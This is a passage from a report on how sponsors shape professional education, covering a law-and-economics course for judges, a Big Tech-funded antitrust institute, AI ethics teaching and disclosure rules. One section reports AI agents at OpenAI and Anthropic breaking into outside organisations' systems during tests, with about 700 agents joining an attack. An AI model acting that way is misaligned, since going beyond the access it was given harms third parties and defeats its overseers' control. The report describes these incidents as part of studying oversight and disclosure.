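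Ash and colleagues put the effect on language at about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an opinion from the middle of the ranking to about the 62nd percentile. The effect was larger before 1987, when these ideas were still new to most judges, and it faded in the long run. The increase in votes against agencies lasted. It was 16 to 17 points in each of the main estimates, including those limited to years when the course was full, when a judge's date of attendance depended most on the queue.

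The judges took concepts from the course, such as cost, incentive and deterrence, which they could apply without running a regression. They do not seem to have taken up the economists' quantitative tools, since their use of statistical language did not rise and may have fallen. They also did not start to write more like law professors.

The result on prison sentences is the most surprising, because the course seems to have changed judges' sentencing even though it barely covered criminal law. One possible explanation is that judges applied the economic theory of deterrence, in which a severe penalty makes up for a small chance of being caught. An economist might prefer fines to prison, but federal judges have limited freedom to impose fines.

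Ash and colleagues suggest that sentences for drug crimes rose less because instructors such as Milton Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs, saw these crimes as victimless. This explanation fits the pattern, but the gap between 8 points and 5 is small compared with the margins of error and could easily be due to chance.

They also estimate that the course could account for about 10% of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. The 5-point figure is their most cautious estimate, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 10% is more an illustration than a finding.

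### Weak points in the evidence

In most versions of the analysis, judges were already becoming more likely to vote against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. Some may have applied because their views were changing, so the apparent effect of the course may include a shift that had begun without it. When the researchers allow each judge a separate trend, or account for how many colleagues had attended, the earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains. They still acknowledge that they can't fully rule out self-selection. Judges waited in a queue rather than being chosen by lottery, so a newly enthusiastic judge could apply sooner.

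The size of the voting effect is also hard to interpret. The manuscript's data summary shows that 87% of all votes in these labour and environmental cases went against the agency. Before attending, judges who later took a course were about four points below judges who never did. A rise of 16 points from there would take them almost to 100%. An effect nearer the bottom of the plausible range would fit these figures better, so the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than its size.

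By Manne's account, the donors were most interested in antitrust, where the results are weakest. The researchers had only about 100 antitrust cases from the years around judges' attendance. Most of their estimates point towards more lenient rulings for companies, but they are too imprecise to be conclusive. The estimate for conservative votes in labour and regulation cases rests on a hand-coded sample of 5% of cases, and some of the other results depend on weighting each year of a judge's rulings equally, regardless of how many cases the judge heard that year.

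Cao (2020), in *Quantifying Economic Reasoning in Court*, applied the same design to trial judges' rulings and found no significant effect of the course. Cao attributes this to limited data, so the result doesn't contradict Ash and colleagues, but it makes it less certain that their findings on regulation extend to trial courts. However, Cao found that judges from law schools with many law-and-economics scholars used more economic reasoning. Judges who scored one standard deviation higher on Cao's measure ruled for the business and against the government about 13 points more often. These are correlations, and students who already liked markets may have chosen those schools.

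Contacts beyond the two weeks of lectures could also have contributed to the change. Some judges went on to advanced courses, and the centre often mailed them material and invited them to other events. Republican appointees who attended the course became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

The main limitation is that nobody ran the same course without corporate money. The study is good evidence that an intensive course can change how experienced professionals decide, but a foundation with no business interests might have had the same effect by hiring the same economists. The donors may have mattered mainly because they made the course possible, free and pleasant enough for nearly half the judiciary to attend.

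### How balanced was the teaching?

The instructors did not all share Manne's politics. Friedman taught alongside Paul Samuelson, a leading liberal economist and fellow Nobel laureate. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne "did not provide for too much balance" and kept the liberals to topics far from their own work. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," Priest wrote. Butler remembers more freedom, though his examples support Priest's point. Samuelson usually chose to talk about personal investment, and the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter used the weather to predict the price of wine, then held a tasting. A list of speakers would therefore have overstated how much disagreement the judges heard.

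One lesson from 1979 shows how the teaching could reframe a problem. The economist Armen Alchian asked the judges to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would not crush it, because cleaner air would raise rents for poor Black residents of Watts, who were used to the smog and paid less because of it. The point about rents is standard economics and easy to overlook. But the example treats clean air as an amenity with a price rather than pollution as a harm that somebody causes, and it leaves out the residents' health and the possibility of helping them with the rent. A judge persuaded by it might see an environmental regulation mainly as a cost to the poor.

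Judges of both parties praised the course. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Robert Carter, a trial judge and self-described social progressive, thought all the economists there had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", yet came away weighing the cost of a social good against the gain. Butler collected many of these tributes for a conference in Manne's honour, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Butler also discloses that Manne was a close friend and his former boss.

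The praise doesn't show that judges resisted the influence. In a broadcast carried by LAist, Naidu said the preliminary results were strongest for judges appointed by Democrats. If that held up, the course mostly influenced the judges whose politics might have seemed to protect them best, perhaps because Republican appointees already agreed with much of it.

### Bias or better reasoning?

A judge who votes differently after studying economics may have learned something, since regulations have costs that judges without economic training can miss. Ash and colleagues point out that nothing in the course was outside mainstream economics. They also cite a 2011 study which found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training. That might be because these judges reasoned more clearly, or because the losing side saw less hope of winning on appeal when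 so many appeals judges had taken the same course.

The pattern of change gives some reason to doubt that the course improved judges' reasoning. Learning to weigh costs and benefits should sometimes lead a judge to support an agency, when a rule prevents more harm than it costs, but on average the judges moved against agencies. Other judges did not cite their opinions more often after the course, as they might have if the reasoning had become more useful. Later research on crime also suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter people more than severe punishment does, so judges who came to favor longer sentences may have adopted an idea that the field later revised.

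This evidence doesn't prove bias, because courts might have favoured agencies too much before 1976, and then a one-way shift would be a correction. To tell the difference, researchers would need cases where they knew the right answer independently, and in most contested regulatory cases nobody does. Ash and colleagues leave readers to judge based on their own views of economics and of the legal thinking that came before it. Butler used to tell the judges in closing sessions that if they did their job properly, there "should not be many different results" in their cases, but that prediction seems to have been wrong.

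Manne described economics as a science, and when judges asked how to use it, he would reply, "that's your problem". But in an early annual report, the centre had promoted its programmes as free of the "monotonous political liberalism" of academic economics, and in 1985 Manne wrote that the best economic arguments supported private property and open markets. He seems to have been as sincere as the lecturer on the Toronto pain course.

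Ash and colleagues think the rigour of economics helped to persuade the judges, who "would have easily seen through clearly biased course material". A listener who knows that an economist leans one way may still be persuaded, because professional norms oblige the economist to report what the analysis implies. If they are right, a respectable course influences professionals more than propaganda does. That would explain why a sponsor might prefer to fund well-regarded academics without interfering in their teaching.

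### The Global Antitrust Institute

Manne's centre moved to George Mason University in Virginia, where it still draws state and federal judges to its events, including an antitrust symposium in February 2026 (Scalia Law's *LEC and George Mason Law Review host 29th Annual Antitrust Symposium* (2026)). The university's law school also houses the Global Antitrust Institute, which opened in 2014 and teaches economics to judges and competition officials. By its own count, the institute has taught more than 250 foreign judges and 230 officials.

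The institute's donors have a more direct stake in the cases its students handle than Manne's donors did. The New York Times obtained hundreds of pages of emails and other documents about the institute in 2020, and RegTech Africa's *Big Tech Funds a Think Tank Pushing for Fewer Rules* reprints the start of the newspaper's article. The documents included cheques from Google and Amazon for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an agreement by the chipmaker Qualcomm to give several million dollars over three years. This money was a large part of the institute's $2.1 million budget for the year to June 2019. Some of the regulators who attended its programmes were scrutinising the same companies.

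In 2019 the institute took 30 officials from 12 countries to a beachfront hotel in Huntington Beach, California, for a week of classes, and paid most of the cost. It also asked Brazil's top antitrust regulator to recruit the country's judges for its conferences, with offers of business-class flights. Manne's first-come rule was meant to prevent this kind of hand-picking.

The reading list for Huntington Beach included a paper by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argues that the usual signs of monopoly power don't apply to technology companies. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, said the institute taught one-sided examples of markets working well on their own. These details come from extracts of the same article on a mailing list (Alphabet workers news, 2020, *A captive academic mouthpiece for Big Tech*). Joshua Wright, who headed the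 institute at the time, had published "Google and the Limits of Antitrust" in 2011 with financial support from Google. He and another economist also wrote the study of antitrust appeals that Ash and colleagues cite.

Nearly 60 US federal judges also went to antitrust seminars in places such as Hawaii, Portugal and Florence over several years, and many of them now oversee major antitrust cases, according to The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025). The records came from a request under Virginia's freedom of information law.

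Besides teaching, the institute argues for policies. In November 2024 it submitted a comment to the Australian competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms (Lipsky, Ginsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Comment of the Global Antitrust Institute*). Douglas Ginsburg, who helped write it, is a federal appeals judge on the institute's faculty. Australian officials had been among the institute's students at Huntington Beach, so an official could hear from the same people as teachers and as advocates, though the institute signs its comments openly.

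Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in 2024 that companies' money was turning experts into advocates. He described a foreign enforcer who attended a training event believing that the trainers had links to the American government. The enforcer later learned that companies the enforcer was scrutinizing had paid for it, and that its content encouraged officials not to intervene (Kanter, in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*). Kanter named no institute, and he was hardly neutral, as his division had won a monopoly case against Google the month before. He did not object to companies arguing their case openly, but he did object to training that hid who had paid for it.

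The institute replies to this kind of criticism on its website. It says it accepts general donations from companies, foundations and individuals, but none that would limit its freedom to carry out its mission. It also says its own faculty and staff write the teaching materials, which are "not subject to review or approval". If this is true, Google did not edit the reading list. But the Toronto lectures favoured their funders' drugs even though there was no sign that the funders had edited them.

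### No comparable study of the institute

Nobody has measured whether the institute's courses change decisions. The New York Times found their impact "difficult to determine". It noted that in 2019 a Brazilian tribunal dismissed three investigations of Google for lack of evidence, but those dismissals may have been justified. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, had the same difficulty with judges' seminars more generally. It counted about 185 federal judges at more than 100 sponsored seminars between July 2008 and 2012, and found cases in which judges later ruled in favour of companies that had funded the seminars. Large companies are in court so often that some such rulings would happen by chance.

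The method that worked for studying Manne's course would be hard to apply here. Competition officials often decide by closing a file, which leaves no signed opinion to analyse, and the institute's foreign students work in many different legal systems. The 60 American judges are easier to follow, but antitrust cases are rare. Ash and colleagues could not get a clear answer on antitrust even though nearly half of all federal judges had taken Manne's course.

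The institute could produce better evidence itself. If 60 officials applied for 30 places, it could draw lots, teach half of them this year and the rest next year, and ask all 60 to assess the same hypothetical merger before the second group took the course. One such class would reliably detect only a very large effect, a gap of about 36 percentage points in the share who would block the merger. Five years of classes, with 150 people in each group, would be enough to detect a gap of about 16 points, roughly the size that Ash and colleagues found in judges' votes against agencies.

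## How far do the lessons of medicine and law carry over to AI?

Researchers who worry about company money in AI have had to borrow much of their evidence from other fields. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies of sponsored conferences came mainly from medicine and public health, and that most were qualitative or covered only a few sponsors. Teaching has had even less attention. Giancotti and colleagues think education has received the least systematic scrutiny of the measures that might make health AI safer. A finding about opioid courses applies to an AI course only if the conditions that produced it are also present there, and each condition has to be checked.

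### What the cases have in common

Doctors decide which drugs their patients take, so a drug company that teaches doctors is teaching its customers. The same is true of Harvey and Legora in law schools, and of Google and Microsoft when they train developers. Manne's donors had little to sell to judges, but they stood to gain if judges became more sceptical of regulation and antitrust. AI courses for judges, regulators and policymakers are more like Manne's programme. The UNESCO and LG course resembles both cases because its learners include developers and policymakers.

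In all these settings, someone other than the learner bears most of the harm. When a doctor overprescribes, the patient may become addicted, and when a recruiter relies on a bad hiring tool, a good applicant may be turned down. The recruiter is less likely to find out about the harm, because doctors see many of their patients again but recruiters rarely hear from rejected applicants. Learners therefore depend on someone to tell them about such harms.

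The evidence is contested in both medicine and AI. Few opioid trials lasted long enough to measure addiction, which left room for overconfident teaching. On AI, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in polluting the evidence to deny risks and delay action. Its example is a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy, which did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to companies. The missing disclosure doesn't make the paper wrong, and a Meta vice president is easy to look up, but a student who read only the paper would not know about these ties.

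Companies can mislead people with accurate research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "distraction science", which is real and even important research that draws attention away from a product and toward other causes of a harm, often the users. Opioid makers funded courses that did something similar by attributing addiction to misuse.

Fabricated legal citations may be a counterpart in AI. A California lawyer was fined $10,000 for an appeal full of invented quotations, according to Higher Ed Dive, so any decent course teaches lawyers to check the software's output. That advice also suits the vendor, because it treats the error as the lawyer's carelessness. A fuller lesson would also cover how often each product invents sources and how much time it saves once someone has checked everything. But university teachers stress checking too, so that emphasis alone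 wouldn't show that a sponsor had influenced a course.

Learners in both fields also struggle to see what a course has left out, and for AI the missing facts may not be public. A student in Toronto could have looked up the strength of oxycodone, but even specialists whom an AI company lets in can't always pass on what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other developers move faster. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had no redactions, but it was based only on Anthropic's own report.

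This secrecy matters less for the omissions in the hiring example, because a teacher doesn't need to see a company's files to ask whether a rejected applicant can appeal or whether the employer needs the tool at all.

### Where the comparison weakens

Cephalon had a particular drug to sell, so researchers could search a course for the phrase used to sell it. An AI company's products usually do many things, and a course it sponsors may never mention them. The company gains if organisations use AI at all, so any bias would probably appear as an assumption that organisations should use it. Researchers who only counted brand names would miss that assumption. The closest medical parallel may be Janssen's coalition, which promoted concern about untreated pain.

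Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* (2026) argues that legal AI companies will want to take over more of lawyers' work if the technology becomes capable enough. It predicts that few will admit this because it would alarm buyers. A vendor could therefore teach an accurate lesson on faster drafting without raising the possibility, although law students have an obvious interest in it. The writer, Oliver Roberts, teaches AI and law but also runs an AI company, Wickard.ai, so he has an interest in schools teaching more about AI.

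Research on AI also lacks an outcome as easy to count as a prescription. When a recruiter fails to ask a vendor about validity, nobody records it. Researchers could compare graduates of law schools that joined Harvey's programme early and late, but law firms choose the software, and a graduate's preference for Harvey wouldn't show which risks that graduate notices. Judges are better subjects for such research because they publish their reasons. If courts adopt AI training in different years, researchers could apply Ash and colleagues' method to rulings about AI-generated evidence.

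Sponsors' interests also vary more in AI than they did in opioids. No opioid maker wanted doctors to prescribe fewer opioids, whereas people in the AI industry publicly disagree about how dangerous their products are and whether governments should regulate them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and aimed to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, and groups campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of election money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had loudly warned about AI a month earlier.

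A company might therefore sponsor a course on catastrophic risks, so we can't assume that all sponsors want learners to worry less. But these disagreements between companies protect learners only if they hear from more than one side, and they don't offset the companies' shared interest in people using AI.

Finally, the facts change much faster in AI. Oxycodone was as strong in 2013 as in 2004, so the Toronto error could have been corrected permanently. Roberts says that AI course material can go out of date from month to month. Errors may therefore disappear sooner, and so may whatever replaces them. But independent teachers will find it harder to keep up, and providers may rewrite a course before researchers finish studying it.

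### The case for company involvement

The case for involving companies is stronger in AI than it was in opioid teaching. Doctors could learn pharmacology from universities, but universities now build few of the leading AI systems. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. A teacher who excludes companies may exclude most of the people who have worked on such systems.

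*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, makes a similar point about companies' research talent and their large-scale data on how people use AI. But some interviewees doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One objected to the assumption that laboratories must know what they are talking about because they have the best scientists.

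Some knowledge reaches the public only when a company releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic then disclosed the same about its own agents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the OpenAI incident by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover whether its safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had gone, so they could not answer two questions that a teacher would probably want to ask.

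Anthropic's account shows how much a course's framing of a new case can depend on when the course is written. At first the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that view, called the models' behaviour misaligned, and agreed to give METR wide access. A course written with the company in August would probably have taught the incidents as a deployable risk, to be fixed by isolating the tests properly. The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, and a good course could use both versions. The Decoder reports that METR has also called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. This would give teachers more cases without giving companies a say in the teaching.

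Employers' needs are another reason to involve companies. More than 100,000 jobs advertised each year call for expertise in AI ethics, according to a 2025 study cited by Higher Ed Dive, and much of the work consists of auditing tools and checking them against the law and the employer's own code. A graduate who could discuss justice but had never audited anything would struggle to get such a job or, once hired, to stop a bad tool.

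Universities can teach some of this themselves. At San Francisco State, Dragutin Petkovic wants students to ask whether a human could shut off a medical tool in an emergency. At the University of Florida, Sonja Schmer-Galunder's students play the roles of programme manager, budget holder and ethicist, and discuss the risks of releasing a product without enough testing. Schmer-Galunder also wants developers to ask whether a product will benefit society, but acknowledges that this is difficult in companies focused on profit.

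The best argument for company involvement in law schools is that it gives students access to current tools. Roberts wants students to see invented citations and overconfident answers in class before they encounter them in practice, and thinks that committees approve new courses too slowly for this technology. Stanford Law School's *The AI Curriculum* describes a school that brings in AI experts from industry but keeps its own capacity to judge their products. The school's library has hired two AI specialists, partly so that it can build more tools itself. Mark Lemley, a professor who co-founded the legal analytics company Lex Machina, has students grade an AI's answers as part of their final exam. Few schools can recruit like Stanford, and for the rest a free licence and a vendor's trainer may be the only realistic way to teach with current software.

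*Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026), which presents several partnerships on teaching the public about AI, argues that reaching large numbers of people requires many organisations to work together, including the companies that make the tools. It also acknowledges the unequal power between those companies and the researchers who work with them.

Together these are good reasons for companies to supply software, money, data and cases, but weaker reasons for letting them help set a course's aims or exam. An engineer can explain how a system failed without deciding whether students should also discuss if anyone needed it.

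### Philanthropic funders

Some of the money for AI training comes from philanthropists who have their own view of which risks matter. One of the largest funders is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it gave $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship and filed the grant under biosecurity and potential risks from advanced AI. The programme became the Horizon Fellowship, run by the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows receive policy training and one or two years of funding to work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks, according to an advertisement for the 2027 fellowships on a Rutgers jobs site.

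In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon fellows worked for each of the majority leader's three main Senate allies on AI legislation. Critics of this funding made much the same complaint that others make about company courses. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might deal with AI only once, so time spent on distant risks would leave less for present ones.

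The funder had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the funder's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Raji argued that licensing AI developers, which some experts in the network supported, would entrench the leading companies.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But according to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also described "ideological diversity" as valuable. A spokesperson for the funder said that it supported many groups that did not share its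 concerns. The spokesperson also said that the rules it favoured would cost the richest companies most, but many experts disputed this. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot's strongest point was that Congress has too few experts of its own to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering it.

Politico's evidence shows who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not what their training covered or whether their offices neglected other harms as a result. Zwetsloot and the funder's spokesperson pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Researchers could check whether the offices hosting those fellows propose different bills. Senators choose whom to host, though, so their own interests would still affect the result.

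Horizon's funding has become more varied since then. US tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave the most, at $11.8 million, or 39%. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by a group that recommends the institute to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Applicants probably wanted that career already, and the figure doesn't show which risks the fellows work on.

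In 2024, the same funder awarded BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, $2,468,511 over two years, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The grant was for general support, so BlueDot could spend it as it chose. But the funder classified it as building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, so it presumably chose BlueDot because the courses already suited its priorities. Philanthropists, like drug companies, can shape a field by choosing whom to support.

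Courses of this kind may therefore have the opposite gaps to company courses. All three outlines compared earlier left out dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, both of which are central to AI safety teaching. A learner who took one course of each kind would probably notice more risks than someone who took two of the same kind. The label "AI safety" also makes a course's focus fairly clear, while learners may expect a general AI ethics course to cover everything important.

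In 2023, Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction." That description has become harder to defend since AI agents broke into outside systems, though those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe and don't settle how Congress should divide its time.

Philanthropy may also become less separate from the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving has given $36 million to Redwood, one of the two groups that investigated OpenAI's agents. The other, METR, relies on donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

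These links are now used in political attacks. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes officials attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. Many of its followers work on safety at the leading AI companies, and the attacks serve to discredit wider concern about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a related charge about groups that warn of AI's harms. Such links are worth disclosing, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong, just as Google's money doesn't show that an antitrust lecture is wrong.

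### Which claims the comparison supports

The comparison with medicine and law makes it likely that companies slant the content of AI ethics courses they help design. In medicine and at Manne's institute, the slant came largely from the choice of teachers, examples and topics, and a company that helps choose these for an AI course can have the same effect even when it acts in good faith. The most likely signs are an assumption that organisations should adopt AI and a shortage of cases about the sponsor's own failures. Missing topics are a less likely sign, since the LG course named more risks than the Oxford one. Where a company only donates software and teachers keep control, the content could still change, but the comparison gives less reason to expect it.

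Company involvement in AI ethics education could affect which risks professionals learn to see. The evidence from medicine is little more than a small pilot by Infeld and colleagues, which used two texts that differed in more than their funding. Boyd's datasheet experiment suggests that documents can direct engineers' attention too, but it was just as small. Widder and colleagues found that many practitioners already have concerns of their own, so if company involvement does narrow the risks people see, it would probably affect beginners most.

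The best evidence from medicine and law about effects on practice comes from experiences quite unlike most AI courses. Manne's course was long and intensive, and the doctors in the resort study had a free holiday. A law student who uses one company's software for three years, or a regulator who attends a week-long residential course, might practise differently as a result. The comparison with medicine and law doesn't support expecting the same from a nine-hour online course or a certificate that takes an afternoon.

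The medical studies mostly measured whether doctors used more of the sponsor's product, so they support the worry that lawyers trained on Harvey will want their firms to buy it. They didn't measure whether doctors stopped raising concerns with colleagues or patients. The judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies are more relevant to that question, but they can't show whether a procurement lawyer trained by a vendor would stop asking for a validity study.

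## Which safeguards keep a sponsor from steering a course?

A university that wants a company's money, software or cases without its influence on the syllabus needs safeguards. Medical schools, accreditors and courts have tried making teachers disclose their ties to companies, barring company staff from decisions about content, and limiting contact between companies and learners. The evidence is strongest for limits on contact, but it comes from studies of gifts and sales visits, not of courses.

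### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort and is often the only safeguard. It relies on people adjusting for a conflict of interest once they know about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether they do, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

In the first experiment, 147 students either guessed the value of the coins in six jars or advised someone who was guessing. The jars held $18.16 on average. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came. The advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers, like the guessers, earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and some of their guessers received a note in large bold type disclosing this incentive.

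| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Guessers who saw the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but their advisers had raised the advice by $4. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Guessers who saw the warning made larger errors than those who didn't. They also earned less, though that difference just misses statistical significance.

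Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers gave worse advice after disclosure. The first, strategic exaggeration, is that an adviser who expects people to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. The second, moral licensing, is that an adviser may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

Students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not disclose this incentive and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accurate estimates suggested about $204,500 either way.

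Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when people could punish bad advice, or when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the reply fits teaching well. A lecturer who never mentions algorithmic monoculture hasn't lied, so students have no lie to catch or punish. Unlike the advisers in the experiments, though, a lecturer rarely earns more for each student misled, so disclosure may do less damage in a classroom than in the laboratory.

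Even if a warning doesn't make teachers behave worse, learners may not be able to use it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers in that direction. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

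Disclosure can also make conflicts of interest seem normal. Persaud, who described the Toronto pain course, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that students start to assume that most of the people they admire take drug company money. Jesse Kancir, then president of the Canadian Federation of Medical Students, disagreed. He said that only about 5% of his lecturers had a conflict to disclose, and that hearing about it made him question what they taught. Both could be right, since disclosures probably make students more skeptical when they are rare.

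The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts in the United States, has had a disclosure policy for privately funded seminars for judges since 2007. An organisation that offers a judge more than $525 in travel, food or lodging to attend must disclose its sponsors, topics, speakers and all its sources of support, according to U.S. Courts. The judge must check that the organisation has done so, then file a report within 30 days. The report stays on the court's website for three years.

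The Center for Public Integrity found that reports from 2008 to 2012 were often hard to find, incomplete or missing, and noted that even a complete report need not state how much each sponsor paid. NPR (2024) found nearly 40 instances in which judges attended events at luxury resorts without properly filing a report on time.

A disclosure form may tell readers little about who funded a course. A federal judge from West Virginia attended a programme that the Global Antitrust Institute held in Maui, Hawaii, in the summer of 2022. U.S. Courts' *Privately Funded Seminar Disclosure Report* lists 16 sessions, including one on digital markets and one on platforms, with five speakers from George Mason University's law school. The only funder it names is the university's own foundation. Google and Amazon had given the institute large sums a few years earlier, but readers could not tell from the form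 whether technology companies were still paying in 2022.

Disclosure forms take little effort to fill in. The larger problem, Cain and Banker warn, is that institutions may rely on disclosure instead of removing conflicts of interest.

### Keeping company staff out of decisions about content

A stronger safeguard lets a company pay for a course but not decide anything about it. American continuing medical education works this way under ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020). The standards apply to companies whose main business is making or selling healthcare products used by or on patients, which ACCME calls "ineligible companies".

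Owners and employees of these companies may not influence the planning, choice of teachers, delivery or evaluation of an accredited course. A subsidiary of such a company can't become an accredited provider, whatever barriers it sets up between itself and its parent. The course provider decides whether to accept a company's money and how to spend it, under an agreement signed by both sides before the course starts. The provider can use the money to lower the fee for everyone but not to pay for learners' travel or hotels, which rules out resort trips like the one doctors took in the 1992 study. It must also tell learners which companies gave support, but can't show their logos.

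ACCME allows company employees to teach or plan in three situations:

- The content has nothing to do with the company's products.
- The content is limited to basic science or research methods, with no recommendations about care.
- The employee is a technician who teaches the safe use of a medical device and doesn't recommend whether or when to use it.

The rule for technicians would suit AI courses well. A vendor's engineer could show recruiters how a hiring tool scores an application and where it tends to fail. Someone with no stake in the sale would then teach the recruiters how to decide whether they need the tool. Recruiters would still learn from the engineer, but the vendor would have no say over the question it has most reason to avoid.

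The standards are looser for people who have ties to a company but don't work for it. A consultant or paid speaker can teach once the provider has taken steps to prevent bias and told learners about the tie. The Toronto lecturer was on companies' speakers' bureaus but, as far as the published accounts show, did not work for them. Rules like these would have required him to disclose his ties but wouldn't automatically have kept him out.

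Separating sponsors from course content also can't remove a bias that teachers already hold. Goodwin and colleagues' findings on the FDA's opioid safety courses suggest that a provider can keep sponsors out of the content and still teach what the sponsors would want taught.

For AI, the biggest gap is in how ACCME defines an ineligible company. ACCME lists software developers and electronic health records companies among the organisations it may accredit. A company that mainly sells general AI tools could therefore be eligible to teach doctors about AI, and its employees would not be automatically excluded as a drug company's staff are. They would still have to give a balanced account and couldn't promote their products during the course. A company that mainly sells diagnostic software for use on patients would presumably be ineligible.

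Other professions also use these standards, so the gap may matter beyond medicine. Eight accrediting bodies had adopted them when ACCME published its information package, and the American Dental Association's *ADA CERP Recognition Standards* (2026), in force since 1 June, include them too. ACCME could change the definition, since it still adds rules. In March 2026, for example, its board banned gift cards and other personal rewards for buying accredited courses, according to ACCME's *Getting Started*.

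Keeping companies separate from teaching gives providers more paperwork and fewer available speakers. Providers must collect details of every financial tie, however small, that planners and teachers have had with ineligible companies over the past 24 months. A similar rule for AI would exclude a larger share of the experts, because so many of them work for AI companies.

### Limits on gifts and sales visits

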